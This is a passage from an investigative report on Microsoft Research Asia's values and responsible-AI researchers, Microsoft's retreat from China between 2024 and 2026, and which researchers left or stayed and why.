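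None of the eleven papers with known author affiliations lists any of the four universities on the Entity List. This is equally consistent with a Microsoft ban already in force by August 2023 and with the group never having taken students from those universities.

Western institutions appear on none of the four 2023 papers with known affiliations, but on four of the seven from 2024. Apart from Jindong Wang, the Western co-authors are Dongkuan Xu of North Carolina State, Damien Teney of the Idiap institute in Switzerland, Shu Wang of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Muhua Huang of the University of Chicago, each on one paper. Xu also wrote a paper with Yi and Xie in March 2024, not counted here, on connecting language models to software tools. The group was finding Western co-authors while Microsoft was under pressure to close the lab. If their number kept growing in 2025, that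 would continue an existing trend and need not mean that the lab's own people had moved abroad.

### What Jindong Wang connected

The co-authorship network stays connected if any one person is removed. Xie is on every paper, so he links everyone else, and without him Yi and Jindong Wang connect the rest. Removing people one at a time is therefore informative only when Xie is already left out, and then there are only two people whose removal would split the remaining network.

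One is Yi, without whom *CDEval*'s five outside authors and the image paper's two would be disconnected from the rest. The other is Jindong Wang, without whom six authors would be disconnected: Cheng Li, Chen, Teney, Linyi Yang of Westlake University, Qingsong Wen of the education company Squirrel AI, and Sunayana Sitaram, whose affiliation on *CultureLLM* is just Microsoft Research. These six worked on the culture papers with Wang and Xie and on none of the other papers.

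Wang wrote only one paper with Yi and Yao, the survey of August 2023, whose five authors were all at the lab. After that he published on values with Xie and people from elsewhere, while Yi and Yao continued to publish with Xie and their students. This looks more like two lines of work under the same senior researcher than one team, and it is some evidence that Wang did not belong to the Social Computing Group.

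How much the lab stood to lose when he left depends on whether the two culture papers count as values papers. If they do, he co-wrote nearly a quarter of the values papers and was the only link besides Xie to six of the 36 authors. Microsoft's list of representative papers omits both culture papers. He co-wrote one of the eight papers it includes from these years, and Xie and Yi co-wrote all eight.

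## Relocation offers and Microsoft's retreat in China, May 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, Microsoft began offering hundreds of its staff in China transfers to other countries. Over the next two years it also cut jobs and closed offices in China. Most of these changes affected the engineers who build and run Microsoft's products. News reports about "Microsoft in China" seldom distinguish those engineers from the research lab, whose history over the same period is rather different.

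### The divisions around the lab

Microsoft Research Asia is one of several Microsoft research and engineering teams in the region. Microsoft also lists the Software Technology Center Asia, which works on products such as Windows and Teams; Microsoft AI Asia, which develops AI for consumers; and Microsoft Cloud and AI China, which includes engineers who work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Most of the relocation offers and job cuts affected Azure staff.

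In late 2024 Lidong Zhou ran the lab and Xiaoyan Zhao ran the cloud division, according to Microsoft's *Leadership team*. Microsoft had about 9,000 employees in China in 2024, according to Xataka On's *Microsoft Wants Its Engineers in China to Leave the Country*, so the lab's 200 people made up roughly 2 per cent of them. Microsoft's overall staff cuts in China are therefore weak evidence of what happened at the lab.

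### The offer of May 2024

Microsoft notified affected staff, including Azure engineers, in mid-May and gave them until 7 June to decide. Feng and Pan's *Microsoft ‘offers relocation for workers in China’* listed the United States, Australia and Ireland as destinations. Xataka On also listed Canada and New Zealand.

The offer was voluntary. Microsoft told the state-run newspaper *China Daily* that it concerned a small number of employees, and that those who stayed "can continue in their current positions". One of Feng and Pan's sources also said that Microsoft had stopped hiring in China. If so, anyone who refused would stay on a team that could not replace those who left.

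American and Chinese officials met in Geneva that week to discuss AI. The Biden administration was also considering a rule that would require licences to sell cloud services to Chinese customers, according to GZERO Media. The rule would have directly affected Azure's business but hardly affected a lab that publishes papers.

The only figure for acceptances comes from an August 2026 Reuters report, which The Standard published in full as *Microsoft retreats in China*. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Microsoft had made the offer to 1,000 top engineers and that only about a third had accepted. That would be about 330 people, or 230 to 270 if Microsoft made 700 to 800 offers, the *Wall Street Journal* count used in the first reports. Microsoft confirmed to Reuters that it had offered transfers in 2024 but gave no numbers.

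The same two people said that many senior engineers neither moved abroad nor stayed at Microsoft, but left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do high-level research and stay near their families. The relocation offer was optional, but it may still have led people to leave Microsoft. A Beijing researcher unsettled by the offer therefore seems more likely to have gone to another institution in Beijing, such as a university, than to a university in the United States.

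### Whether the offer reached the lab

None of these reports lists the lab's researchers among the people who received the offer. Feng and Pan described the recipients as China-based employees working in AI, "including" Azure staff, which could include the lab's researchers. Reuters reported that Microsoft considered shutting the lab and decided instead to relocate some of its top talent, which sounds more like the Vancouver plan of 2023 than the offer of 2024. It then discussed the offer to the 1,000 engineers without connecting it to the lab.

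Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, probably had enough staff in China in 2024 to account for almost all of the 700 to 1,000 relocation offers. In June 2026 Microsoft cut 200 to 400 Azure jobs in China, about half of Azure's staff there according to a Digitimes estimate repeated by the Miami Herald. That would put Azure's staff in China at 400 to 800 just before the cut. Two earlier rounds of departures had already reduced the number, so it must have been higher in 2024.

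As a rough calculation, suppose Microsoft made the offer to all six responsible-AI researchers and each had an independent one-in-three chance of accepting. On average, two would have taken Microsoft jobs abroad, and the chance that nobody did would be (2/3)⁶, or about 9 per cent. If none of the six transferred, that would be mild evidence that the offer didn't cover them. The evidence would be only mild because a senior researcher with students and a long-standing team in Beijing may be harder to move than a cloud engineer.

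The relocation offer most likely went to the cloud division and perhaps a few other AI engineers, and the lab likely had its own, smaller scheme for moving people to Vancouver. Nobody has confirmed this publicly.

### US rules that took effect in 2025

The US Treasury Department's rule on outbound investment took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans some American investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or certain AI systems, and requires investors to report others. The Biden administration was drafting this policy when it asked Microsoft about the lab.

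The final rule had little effect on the lab. It mainly targets American investment in other people's companies. It exempts money that an American company sends to a subsidiary it controls, as long as the money supports work the rule doesn't cover or continues work the subsidiary was doing before the rule took effect. Microsoft could therefore keep funding the lab in Beijing. It would have had to examine more closely any new project there to train a very large model, but the rule doesn't cover scoring a chatbot's advice about an ageing father.

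The Justice Department's Data Security Program took effect in April 2025. It restricts American organisations from transferring certain datasets to employees and vendors, including those in China, as TweakTown's *Microsoft is reportedly cutting hundreds of Azure jobs in China* explained. The datasets are large collections of sensitive information about Americans, such as their health, finances, fingerprints and movements, along with some data about the government.

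This is a serious matter for a cloud company, because an engineer in Shanghai who repairs a system that stores American customers' records may be able to see those records. Research on model values mostly uses invented questions and a model's replies to them, which are not sensitive data about anyone. The lab's older work on recommender systems is more exposed, because those systems learn from records of what people click and buy. A project of that kind could fall under the programme if it used the records of enough identifiable Americans.

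China also restricts data leaving the country. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Hundreds of Azure Jobs in China* cites the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021. Azure in mainland China runs as a separate system under a local partner, 21Vianet. Engineers in China who work on the global version of Azure are therefore doing cross-border work that the US and Chinese governments have both been restricting.

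### Closures and job cuts, 2025 to 2026

Early in 2025 Microsoft closed its IoT & AI Insider Lab in Shanghai's Zhangjiang technology zone. The lab had opened in 2019 to help companies in China develop AI and internet-connected devices. Microsoft Research Asia kept its Shanghai site, though the headline of Chen's article, *Microsoft shutters AI lab in Shanghai, signalling a broader pullback from China*, could suggest otherwise. People working near the closed lab told Chen that it had shut in January or February, and by the end of March the logo had gone from the entrance.

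Trivium China's *Is Microsoft quiet-quitting China?* (2025) connected the closure with Microsoft's quiet suspension that spring of some services to mainland clients, including Sun Yat-sen University and the genomics company BGI. Trivium said its guess was that Microsoft was reducing its risk of breaching US sanctions. Sun Yat-sen University is not on the Entity List, though a supercomputing centre it houses is. If Microsoft became as careful about research partners as it apparently was about customers, it could also become cautious about universities that no US rule names.

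In April, Chinese media reported that Wicresoft, a joint venture that handled after-sales support for Microsoft, would end its operations in China. About 2,000 people would lose their jobs because Microsoft had decided to stop outsourcing that support to the venture (Reuters, *Microsoft venture Wicresoft to halt China operations, lay off staff, report says*). This was the largest single cut of the period, though it was unrelated to research.

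The terms for Azure staff then became harsher:

| Date | Staff | Jobs on offer abroad | Staff who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 700 to 1,000, mostly in cloud and machine learning | United States, Australia, Ireland, Canada, New Zealand | Could keep their jobs |
| October 2025 | Azure staff in Shanghai, number unknown | Australia, for some | Lost their jobs |
| June 2026 | 200 to 400 Azure staff in Beijing and Shanghai | Canada, for some | Lost their jobs |

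The October 2025 round of layoffs began on the 10th with an email to staff headed "Important Business Update". Pandaily's *Reports* (2025) put the severance pay at "N+4", which is normally one month's pay for each year of service plus four months. That was about three months less than Microsoft had paid in an earlier round in July, according to TechNode's *Microsoft reportedly lays off Shanghai Azure staff amid ongoing global restructuring* (2025). The company had cut more than 15,000 jobs worldwide since May, and a spokesperson described such changes as "a necessary and routine part" of managing a business. Given the scale of those cuts, Microsoft might have eliminated some of the Shanghai jobs even if relations between the US and China had been good.

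The case for a political cause is stronger for the June 2026 cuts. Feng (2026), in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs*, spoke to five people affected, and several employees linked the cuts to tightening data rules in Washington and Beijing. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft cuts hundreds of Azure cloud jobs in China*, noted that Microsoft spared its other engineering teams. If the company had only wanted to save money in China, it would have had no particular reason to single out cloud staff. Microsoft itself mentioned only that it had offered eligible employees an optional transfer.

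Feng listed the developer division, the Software Technology Center Asia and the Microsoft AI teams in Shanghai and Suzhou as unaffected. The research lab is not listed as unaffected or as having lost staff.

### The research lab in the same period

While the cloud division shrank, the lab opened new sites outside China. The Singapore lab started in July 2025, and Tokyo was another recent addition. A Microsoft Research (2025) profile of Xinxing Xu, a researcher at the Singapore site, lists the site's aims as using AI in industry, basic research, and responsible uses of AI that benefit society. Xu's own project, with the hospital group SingHealth, is on precision medicine.

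The third aim is close to the Social Computing Group's work. Researchers in Singapore were increasingly interested in "societal AI", meaning systems that suit Southeast Asian cultures and that people there can trust, and were working on it with colleagues elsewhere. A chatbot that advises a user in Singapore or Jakarta about family duty raises the questions that Value Compass addresses. Singapore was therefore a natural place for a Beijing values researcher to move without changing employer or subject, and perhaps an easier one than Vancouver for someone with parents in China.

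There is no sign that Microsoft staffed the site by moving the Beijing group there. Xu did a doctorate in Singapore, worked at a government research institute there and joined Microsoft Research Asia only in 2024. The profile also included an invitation for outside applications and a promise of closer ties with three local universities. Xu's career proves little about the rest of the staff, but it is consistent with local recruitment.

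Microsoft Research was still hiring for Microsoft Research Asia on 3 December 2025, when it advertised for a senior or principal researcher to work on large language models and related subjects. The notice appeared under the Asia-Pacific region, and the post could have been in Singapore, Tokyo or Beijing. If Microsoft did stop hiring in China in 2024, the lab could grow only elsewhere, and a larger share of its staff would be outside Beijing even if nobody there resigned.

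### Why Microsoft stayed

Reuters reported on 14 August 2026, the date on AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), that at least 15 Microsoft branch offices and joint ventures in China had closed in five years, according to corporate filings. Five company sources described a strategy of retreat. One of them said that Microsoft had considered leaving the Chinese market altogether in 2023, because some executives thought the revenue did not justify the political risk, but that it had no current plans to leave.

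Much of the retreat had commercial causes. Since 2017 the Chinese government has steered its own offices and state-owned companies towards domestic software. Reuters found that five of six official purchasing guides from December 2023 to May 2026 did not recommend Microsoft. A branch office that sold Windows to local governments had little left to do, regardless of Washington's views on AI labs in Beijing. The 15 closures are therefore better evidence of falling sales than of changes in research.

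Microsoft stayed in China for two main reasons, according to the people who spoke to Reuters. It had a profitable business helping Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, run their operations overseas, and it believed it needed to be in China to recruit the country's engineers. The second reason supports keeping the lab in particular, since its interns and alumni have been one of Microsoft's main links to that talent.

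Reuters also strengthened the evidence that Microsoft had considered closing the lab. Two people told Reuters that it had, as sources had told the *New York Times* in January 2024, when Peter Lee, then the head of Microsoft Research, denied it. The two outlets may have spoken to the same people, and Reuters did not say when the discussion took place. Still, their sources' agreement deserves more weight than Lee's denial, because he had reason to reassure researchers who were reading the news.

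According to the report, Microsoft lost roughly 17 per cent of its staff in China each year in the mid-2010s. Alain Crozier, who ran its business there until 2021, told Reuters that the company later brought the rate below 10 per cent, partly by offering people jobs elsewhere in the world. The lower rate is close to the one in ten used in the earlier illustration, which gave a 47 per cent chance that at least one of the six responsible-AI researchers leaves within a year. At 17 per cent, that chance rises to 67 per cent within a year and 89 per cent within two.

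Researchers may of course behave differently from sales staff, but both rates come from years before any of the curbs.

### New leaders in 2026

In March 2026 Lee stepped down as head of Microsoft Research, which he had led since September 2022, a month before the first chip rule. According to GeekWire, Igor Tsyganskiy replaced him while remaining the company's global chief information security officer. Lee took a new post as president of Microsoft Science and said he wanted fewer management duties and more time for technical work. Stiffler (2026) reported in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* that by the start of October Lee had announced he was leaving Microsoft.

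The lab lost an executive who had defended it in public, and its parent organisation passed to Tsyganskiy, who is responsible for Microsoft's security. Microsoft has not linked the change to China, and Tsyganskiy's announcement praised basic research in general terms. Earlier worries about Chinese hacking could still make the appointment look like a warning to Beijing.

Qi Zhang became chairman of the Microsoft Asia-Pacific R&D Group, the umbrella organisation for the company's research and engineering teams in the region, on 28 September 2026 after Yongdong Wang retired, according to 中金在线's *张祺博士出任微软亚太研发集团主席* (2026). Zhang had spent his career on search advertising, Azure and other products, and had taken over the Software Technology Center Asia earlier that year. The chairmanship is separate from the post of managing director of Microsoft Research Asia, which Lidong Zhou held in 2024. Zhou's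 portrait was still on the lab's web page in June 2026.

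## Who left, where they went and why

Two researchers who worked on trustworthy AI at the lab are known to have left since the first chip rule. Jindong Wang, one of the six in the 2023 staff table, became an assistant professor at William & Mary in January 2025. Xiting Wang, who chaired the lab's first responsible-AI lecture, was publishing from Renmin University by November 2023. Neither is known to have publicly blamed US policy or Microsoft for leaving.

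### Jindong Wang's work in Beijing

Jindong Wang joined the lab in 2019, the year he finished his doctorate at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Wang's website from his Beijing years, he visited Qiang Yang's group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2018.

His early research dealt with training models when suitable data is scarce. He worked on transfer learning, which applies what a model learned from one dataset to another, and semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. FlexMatch, one of his best-known methods, is semi-supervised. A model predicts labels for unlabelled pictures, then trains on the predictions that pass a confidence threshold. If the threshold is the same for every category, predictions for difficult categories rarely reach it and the model learns little about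 them. FlexMatch lowers the threshold for categories the model is learning slowly.

He also worked on federated learning, which trains a shared model without moving each user's data. His paper on health data, FedHealth, won a prize at a 2019 workshop, and Microsoft Research described it as the most cited paper on federated learning in healthcare. This work falls within responsible AI as defined here because it concerns robustness and privacy, though it had little to do with a chatbot's values.

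After chatbots arrived, he turned to testing them. He led PromptBench, a software toolkit that includes tests of how much a model's answers change when the wording of a question changes. A chatbot that gave the woman different advice because she misspelled "father" would do badly on such a test. DyVal, a 2024 paper, addressed the leaking of test questions into training data. Its program builds a small graph in which some values depend on others, such as a chain of sums, and turns the graph into a question in ordinary language. The program can compute the right answer from the graph, and it can make the question harder by making the graph larger.

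*Raising the Bar*, a paper from the Social Computing Group, addressed the same problem for questions about values, but Jindong Wang was not an author.

In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, Wang wrote that he had thought he understood current AI models but found it "extremely difficult to really know why large language models can generalize (or not)". He therefore moved into understanding and evaluating AI. He gave DyVal as his example of research relevant to existential safety, the prevention of catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple humanity. He did not mention changing employers.

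### What he has built in Virginia

William & Mary hired Jindong Wang into its data science department. His page there lists AI for the social sciences, transfer learning and large language models among his interests. Before he arrived, he advertised for doctoral students in *Professor Jindong Wang from William Mary is Recruiting Fully Funded PhD Students*. The new group's subjects were to be machine learning based on large models, the philosophy of language models, and the intersection of AI and social science. Research on values could fit under the last two.

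His first large grants were for other topics. William & Mary announced two awards in an article that its communications team wrote with help from ChatGPT. Its praise is weak evidence, but it gives specific amounts. Amazon gave him $70,000 plus $30,000 in credits for its cloud service, and Google gave him $30,000.

The Amazon project is about teams of AI agents, copies of a language model that divide up a task and message one another. Jindong Wang wants to learn the best way to link the agents for each task. Six agents have 30 possible one-way links, and using all of them is slow and expensive, but in a simple chain an early mistake passes to every later agent. The Google project looks for ways to correct the bias and noise that models pick up from their training data, without access to that data. This is a sensible aim for a professor, since companies seldom let outsiders see their training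 data.

According to a copy of Wang's current site, Nvidia granted him four graphics processors in December 2025, and Google gave him access to its own AI chips in April 2026. Microsoft also funds him, so he seems to have left on good terms. *Nature* accepted a paper he worked on about general scales for evaluating AI in December 2025, and a journal in the same family accepted another, on language models as teachers for particular school grades, in February 2026. In 2026 he was still recruiting doctoral students for spring 2027.

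### Why he moved

Jindong Wang has given no public reason for leaving Beijing. In his recruiting notice, he argued that a small university has more resources for each student, and listed partners including Carnegie Mellon and Peking University.

The dates suggest that he began looking for a job before Microsoft made its relocation offers in mid-May 2024. American universities usually advertise professorships in the autumn, interview in the winter and make offers by spring, so someone who starts in January 2025 has probably applied in the autumn or winter of 2023. He might have been hired faster than usual, or outside the normal cycle. But *CulturePark*, the paper on cultural data that he first posted in May 2024, lists him at William & Mary. If the first version included that affiliation, he had accepted the job within about two weeks of Microsoft's offers and must have been talking to the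 university well before them. He may instead have added it when he revised the paper.

The chip rule of October 2022, the Vancouver plan and the limits on early access to GPT-4 all came before his likely application. Any of them could have contributed, but moving to a university would have been an odd way to solve those problems. A professor outside Microsoft gets no early access to OpenAI's models either, whereas Microsoft's researchers in Vancouver reportedly could use the OpenAI systems they needed. If he was short of computing power, four donated processors were unlikely to make up for leaving one of the world's largest technology companies. He promised "ample GPU resources" in his notice, but the total is not public, and a company lab of that size would normally have more. A researcher who mainly wanted to escape Microsoft's limits on its China staff had better reason to ask for a transfer.

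The appeal of a university is easier to see. By early 2024 he was already doing much of a professor's work. He had written a textbook on transfer learning, taught tutorials at four conferences, accepted an associate editor's post at a journal and supervised more than ten interns in Beijing. A professor can also choose the group's subjects and keep doctoral students for years, whereas interns leave after a few months.

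He was also easy to hire. His site listed more than 8,000 citations in early 2024, and he reported more than 14,000 in the notice he wrote before moving. Much of the increase probably came from the surge of interest in testing language models, on which he had co-written a widely read survey. William & Mary was expanding too. In July 2025 it launched a School of Computing, Data Sciences & Physics, its first new school in more than 50 years, according to W&M Alumni Magazine's *Fall 2025 Issue* (2025). He had arrived six months earlier, when a university planning such a school would have wanted people like him.

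US policy may still have influenced his choice of country. With his record, he could probably have found a professorship in China, but if he expected relations to get worse, he might have preferred the United States, where he could use restricted chips and apply for American grants. He hasn't said whether this mattered, and he might have chosen the United States for its students or funding rather than because of Microsoft's limits. On the evidence available, he most likely left because he wanted to be a professor, and would probably have left without the curbs.

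### Xiting Wang's move to Renmin University

The evidence for Xiting Wang's move is a change of affiliation on the values papers between August and November 2023. That would fit a start in September, when the Chinese academic year begins. Authors sometimes keep an old affiliation on a paper they wrote before moving, so the move could have been a little earlier.

The move came almost a year after the first chip rule and at about the same time as the second. The relocation offers of 2024 came too late to have caused it. The Vancouver plan could have caused it, but only if Renmin hired unusually fast.

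Very little about the move suggests an attempt to escape US restrictions. Renmin is in Beijing, like the lab, and its professors have no better access to American chips or unreleased American models than Microsoft employees there. Renmin also had old links to the group through Jing Yao and one of Xing Xie's former interns.

The subject also stayed close to the lab's. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers on language technology, lists the 2026 paper *Safe-SAIL* under Xiting Wang. *Safe-SAIL* uses sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity down into many separate features, each ideally representing one idea. Safety-related ideas come up rarely, so it is hard to know which autoencoder will isolate them well, and explaining every feature in detail takes too many resources. *Safe-SAIL* offers a framework for dealing with both problems. Unlike scoring a model's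 answers, inspecting its internal activity is a way to judge its safety that does not depend on the model answering honestly.

Policy may have been a motive, since someone worried about the lab's future might prefer a permanent post nearby. But there is no testimony for this, and it is ordinary for an established researcher at a company lab to take a job at a good local university.

### Rival companies

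No member of the values and trustworthiness staff is known to have joined a Chinese company, but such a move would be easier to miss than a move to a university. Professors need students, so they announce a new post months ahead and keep a public list of grants and papers, as Jindong Wang does. A researcher who joins a technology company may announce nothing and may also publish less.

The number of leavers is also small. If people leaving the lab were equally likely to go to a university or a company, two leavers would both choose universities one time in four by chance, so two cases are too few to show that these researchers prefer universities.

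Rivals have hired from the lab as a whole. Its alumni include senior leaders at the Chinese AI companies SenseTime and DeepSeek, according to The Standard, and Microsoft was trying to stop Chinese rivals from poaching its staff well before the present restrictions. According to JW Insights' summary of the *Financial Times* report on the Vancouver plan, a consultant who had worked with Microsoft said many former colleagues had joined Chinese technology firms.

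Pandaily's *Sources Say Senior Principal Research Manager Wang Jingdong Left Microsoft Research Asia* is about Jingdong Wang, a computer vision researcher and manager in the Visual Computing Group, whose name differs by one letter from that of the William & Mary professor. People familiar with the matter said he had left and might be preparing to join Baidu, the Chinese search company. Pandaily described the Baidu job as a prediction, based partly on a vacancy there. Confusing him with the professor would wrongly suggest that a values researcher had moved to a rival company, when none of them made such a move.

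### Two more departures from Microsoft

Jing Liu, a senior researcher on computer systems in the wider lab, announced on 30 November 2026 that she would become an assistant professor at the University of Utah in January 2027, according to *FAST 最佳论文得主、微软亚研刘璟，将入职犹他大学，正招募 PhD 和 RA* on 雷峰网 (Leiphone). The site reports that she finished her doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2024 and joined the lab that October.

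Like Jindong Wang, Liu was a senior researcher who took a junior professorship at an American public university, starting in January, and began recruiting students before she arrived. She had recently designed a file system that recovers quickly after a crash. It survived more than 30,000 deliberately induced faults without losing data, and the paper won a prize at a leading storage conference in 2025.

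Some of Liu's later work is close to AI safety. YoloFS, a file system for AI agents, holds an agent's changes until they are approved and saves snapshots so the agent can undo mistakes. On 11 test tasks with a hidden destructive step, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on YoloFS, corrected its own error in eight. Liu might count as a responsible-AI researcher under a generous reading of the definition, but she joined too late for the 2023 table and did not work on values.

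The curbs are a poor explanation for her leaving because she arrived after most of them. She took the job even though, by October 2024, the chip rules were in force, American newspapers had covered the argument over closing the lab, and Microsoft had made its relocation offers. Later events, such as the cloud job cuts of June 2026 or the new leadership of Microsoft Research, could have changed her mind, though 雷峰网 mentions no such reason. She may not have worked in China, since the lab also has a site in Vancouver and Microsoft had reportedly stopped hiring in China by the time she joined. Spending two years in industry between a doctorate and a professorship is common in computer science.

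Li Hongzhi went in the opposite direction, leaving Microsoft AI Asia, where Li led the generative AI group, to become a tenured professor at Tongji University in Shanghai in 2026. VnExpress International's *Microsoft loses senior scientist Li Hongzhi to China's Tongji University* described the move as a loss for Microsoft. It was, but it is less clear that Microsoft lost a China-based employee.

According to a *South China Morning Post* article reposted by the forum user AernaLingus, Li joined Microsoft Research at its headquarters in Washington state after a doctorate at Columbia University, and rose there over more than ten years. The university said that Li had "recently returned to China". If so, Li may have led the Asian group from the United States, and Microsoft's limits on its Beijing staff would hardly have applied. Policy could have influenced the move in another way, for example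 if Li felt less welcome in America, but the *Post* asked for comment and printed none.

Tongji could offer Li a position at its new Institute of AI for Engineering, whose executive dean, Hua Xiansheng, spent more than 14 years at Microsoft Research and is now Li's boss. Former colleagues often recruit one another. Li's move is good evidence that Chinese universities can attract senior people from Microsoft, but it is almost no evidence about the values researchers.

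| Person | Last post at Microsoft | Destination | When | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiting Wang | Principal researcher at the lab | Renmin University, Beijing | Between August and November 2023 | Academic post nearby; evidence thin |
| Jindong Wang | Senior researcher at the lab | William & Mary, Virginia | January 2025 | Academic post; policy may have affected the choice of country |
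| Li Hongzhi | Head of generative AI group, Microsoft AI Asia | Tongji University, Shanghai | 2026 | Academic post and former colleagues; possibly a return from the US |
| Jing Liu | Senior researcher at the lab | University of Utah | January 2027 | Academic post; joined after most of the curbs |

### Interns

Interns' later careers show where the lab's methods spread, but not whether it was losing staff. Some students Jindong Wang supervised at Microsoft went on to doctorates at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and at "UW", presumably the University of Washington. Others joined Google DeepMind or Microsoft. He doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether any worked on values.

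The interns on the values papers already had a university or institute to go back to. The clearest case of an intern who later took an academic post is the Renmin associate professor who interned with Xie in 2018, four years before the first chip rule.

### Curbs, professorships and rival offers

Moving on is a tradition at the lab. Former staff, interns and visitors founded an alumni association in November 2016. According to Microsoft Research's page on the association, alumni lead teams in Chinese technology companies, teach at universities and start firms. The association has branches in Seattle, Silicon Valley, Hangzhou, Shanghai, Suzhou and the area around Hong Kong and Guangzhou. Its president, Harry Shum, who once ran the lab, writes that everyone who leaves feels some of the attachment people have to their old school.

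The known departures among the responsible-AI researchers are no more frequent than would be expected from this tradition. Including Xiting Wang and the six in the table, there were seven researchers at the start of 2023, and two are known to have left by January 2025. If each had a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of two or more leaving within two years. At the annual rate of 17 per cent that Microsoft recorded across China in the mid-2010s, the chance would be about 69 per cent. Two departures are unremarkable even though Xiting Wang is counted partly because of having left, which makes the group look less stable than it was.

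Policy may still have been one of several causes, despite the low count. The Standard reported that political pressure had made it harder for Microsoft to keep talented people, and that export controls had cut its engineers in China off from some of the newest technology. One researcher told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that there was "a risk in having our best researchers here", especially in machine learning.

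The relocation offers could also have unsettled people who never received one. GZERO Media's *Is it time for US AI companies to leave China?* described them as a sign that American companies might not be able to work on AI in China for much longer, and a values researcher in Beijing could easily have concluded the same. But someone who began looking for a US professorship in May 2024 would normally have applied that autumn and started in autumn 2025, so any departures the offers prompted among the values staff should appear from late 2025 onwards. No departure that fits this pattern is known.

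## Who stayed in Beijing

Five of the six researchers in the 2023 staff table still worked at the lab in the summer of 2026: Xing Xie, Xiaoyuan Yi, Jing Yao, Jianxun Lian and Fangzhao Wu. Jindong Wang is the only one known to have left. Nearly all the evidence comes from Microsoft's web pages, which are often out of date, so it helps to check whether they are right about people whose moves other sources confirm.

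### The names on Microsoft's pages

The lab's web page, which Microsoft Research (1998) last edited on 26 May 2026, lists about 110 people, including all five. It omits Jindong Wang and Xiting Wang, so Microsoft does remove people who leave. But it also omits Jing Liu, the systems researcher who is moving to Utah, although she joined in October 2024 and was still at the lab at the time of the edit. A missing name therefore proves little. Being listed is better evidence that someone is still at the lab, but the list could be some months out of date, because both Wangs had left more than a year before the edit and it is unclear how soon Microsoft removed them.

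Microsoft Research also lists the Societal AI programme as active. It last edited the programme's record on 12 June 2026, and the same version was still online in October. The record lists Lian, Wu, Yao, Yi, Haotian Li and Yang Ou. It omits Xie, but this does not suggest that he had left, because the lab's own page showed him among its leaders a few weeks earlier.

Neither Haotian Li nor Ou is in the 2023 table. Account numbers on Microsoft's staff pages seem to rise with time, and Li's falls between those of Yao, who joined in July 2022, and Xinxing Xu of the Singapore site, who joined in 2024. Li probably joined between those dates, so the programme may have gained a researcher around the time Jindong Wang was preparing to leave.

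In August 2026, Lian's Microsoft Research profile included an advertisement for interns, which suggests Lian planned to stay, since people about to resign seldom recruit interns. Yi's profile was also online that month, but it is little evidence that Yi still worked there because it seems not to have been updated for years. It gave Yi's title as "Researcher", although a Microsoft Research article posted in March 2026 called Yi a senior researcher, and it listed poetry generation among Yi's interests but didn't mention model values.

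| Name | Most recent title | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Xing Xie | Assistant managing director (April 2026) | Among the leaders on the lab's page, May 2026 |
| Xiaoyuan Yi | Senior researcher (March 2026) | Societal AI record, June 2026; profile online in August |
| Jing Yao | Researcher (undated) | Societal AI record, June 2026 |
| Jianxun Lian | Principal researcher (August 2026) | Profile advertising for interns, August 2026 |
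| Fangzhao Wu | Principal researcher (October 2022) | Societal AI record, June 2026 |
| Jindong Wang | Assistant professor, William & Mary | At the university since January 2025 |

There is no known announcement or news report that any of the five has left. But Liu announced her move only about a month before her new job was due to start, so one of the five could have accepted a post without announcing it.

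If all five are still there at the end of 2026, the group will have kept its members at least as well as an ordinary team. The chance that at least five of the six would remain after three years is about 48 per cent at the 10 per cent annual departure rate used earlier, and about 19 per cent at a 17 per cent rate.

The lab's list covers every site from Shanghai to Vancouver, so being on it does not show that someone works in Beijing. The evidence is strongest for Xie, who in 2025 was named a Beijing Model Worker, an honour for people who work in the city. No recent page names a city for the other four. It is reasonable to presume that they are in Beijing, because the group was recruiting interns there in 2024 and there is no sign that any of the four has moved since.

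### Xie's promotion

In July 2024 Microsoft Research still described Xie as a partner research manager. By April 2026 he was an assistant managing director of the lab, according to Microsoft Research's *Xing Xie*. Microsoft uploaded his portrait for the leadership page in October 2025, so he probably had the post by then. He ranks below Lidong Zhou, the managing director, and Baining Guo, the deputy, and shares his title with Yan Lu.

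Microsoft would have had grounds to promote Xie even without his work on AI and society, so the promotion may not have been a reward for it. He had been at the lab for more than 20 years, and his profile lists many prizes for older research. Between 2019 and 2023 he won five test-of-time awards from conferences on data mining, mobile data and geographic information.

The lab's management seems to have changed more than its group of values researchers. The data behind the lab's web page still contains an older list of six leaders, with portraits uploaded as late as January 2022. Only Zhou and Guo are still listed as leaders in the 2026 version. The other four, Dongmei Zhang, Tie-Yan Liu, Lili Qiu and Mao Yang, aren't on the staff list either. They may have moved elsewhere in Microsoft, or the staff list may be incomplete, since it also omits Jing Liu.

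The promotion put the person who co-wrote every values paper of 2023 and 2024 among the lab's leaders, which makes the programme harder to close quietly. Managing a whole lab also leaves less time for papers, so Yi's part in supervising the students may matter more than it did.

### The white paper and the lectures

In March 2025 the group published a white paper, "Societal AI: Research Challenges and Opportunities", built around the programme's ten research questions. One is how to align AI with diverse human values, and another is how regulation should change to govern AI responsibly and encourage global cooperation.

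Zhou wrote an endorsement arguing that "developing more powerful AI models is not enough". Praise from a managing director is easy to give and doesn't show how much funding the work received, but its timing is more informative. In January 2024 Microsoft had told the *New York Times* that its guardrails kept the lab away from politically sensitive work. Fourteen months later Zhou, as head of the lab, endorsed an agenda on human values and AI law, so Microsoft evidently did not consider those subjects forbidden.

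James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, wrote the other endorsement and called the paper "a critical first step". He had lectured for the programme six months earlier, so he was not a fully independent judge.

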